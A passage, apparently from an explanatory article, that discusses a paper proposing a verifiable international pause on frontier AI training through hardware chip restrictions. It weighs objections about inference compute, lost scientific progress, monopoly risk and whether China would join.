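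Models could also become more capable even if chips were limited to inference. Faster inference chips would make it cheaper to run a model for longer on each question, which improves its answers without new training. Restricting the chips to approved models would help only if those models remained safe when people used them in new ways.

A decade without new frontier models could delay medical and scientific discoveries, which is one of Amodei's reasons for opposing a pause. The paper replies that slower progress is the purpose of the plan, and that people could still use existing models and keep much of the economic benefit. It also suggests internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training chips for declared and open projects. It concedes that the companies that own the approved models could become privileged monopolists unless governments regulated them.

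The worry that authoritarian states would pull ahead applies mainly to a pause that they don't join. The plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause, but that each will do so only if it can verify that the other has. Fithian says China has less total AI hardware than OpenAI, so it would struggle to overtake in secret. If China openly refused to pause, the other chip-producing countries could slow it down, but he thinks imposing a pause on a superpower would be much harder than agreeing on one. Zvi says Amodei's argument about authoritarian states is an objection to stopping without China, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone.

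Wesley Holliday, a philosopher and co-author, told Nautilus that political willingness may be the hardest part. He thinks it could change within months if AI-assisted attacks crippled important infrastructure. But the stock of training chips keeps growing, and the number needed to train a dangerous model keeps falling. If governments waited for such an attack before seeking a hardwired pause, they might have many more chips to find, and the pause might work for fewer years.
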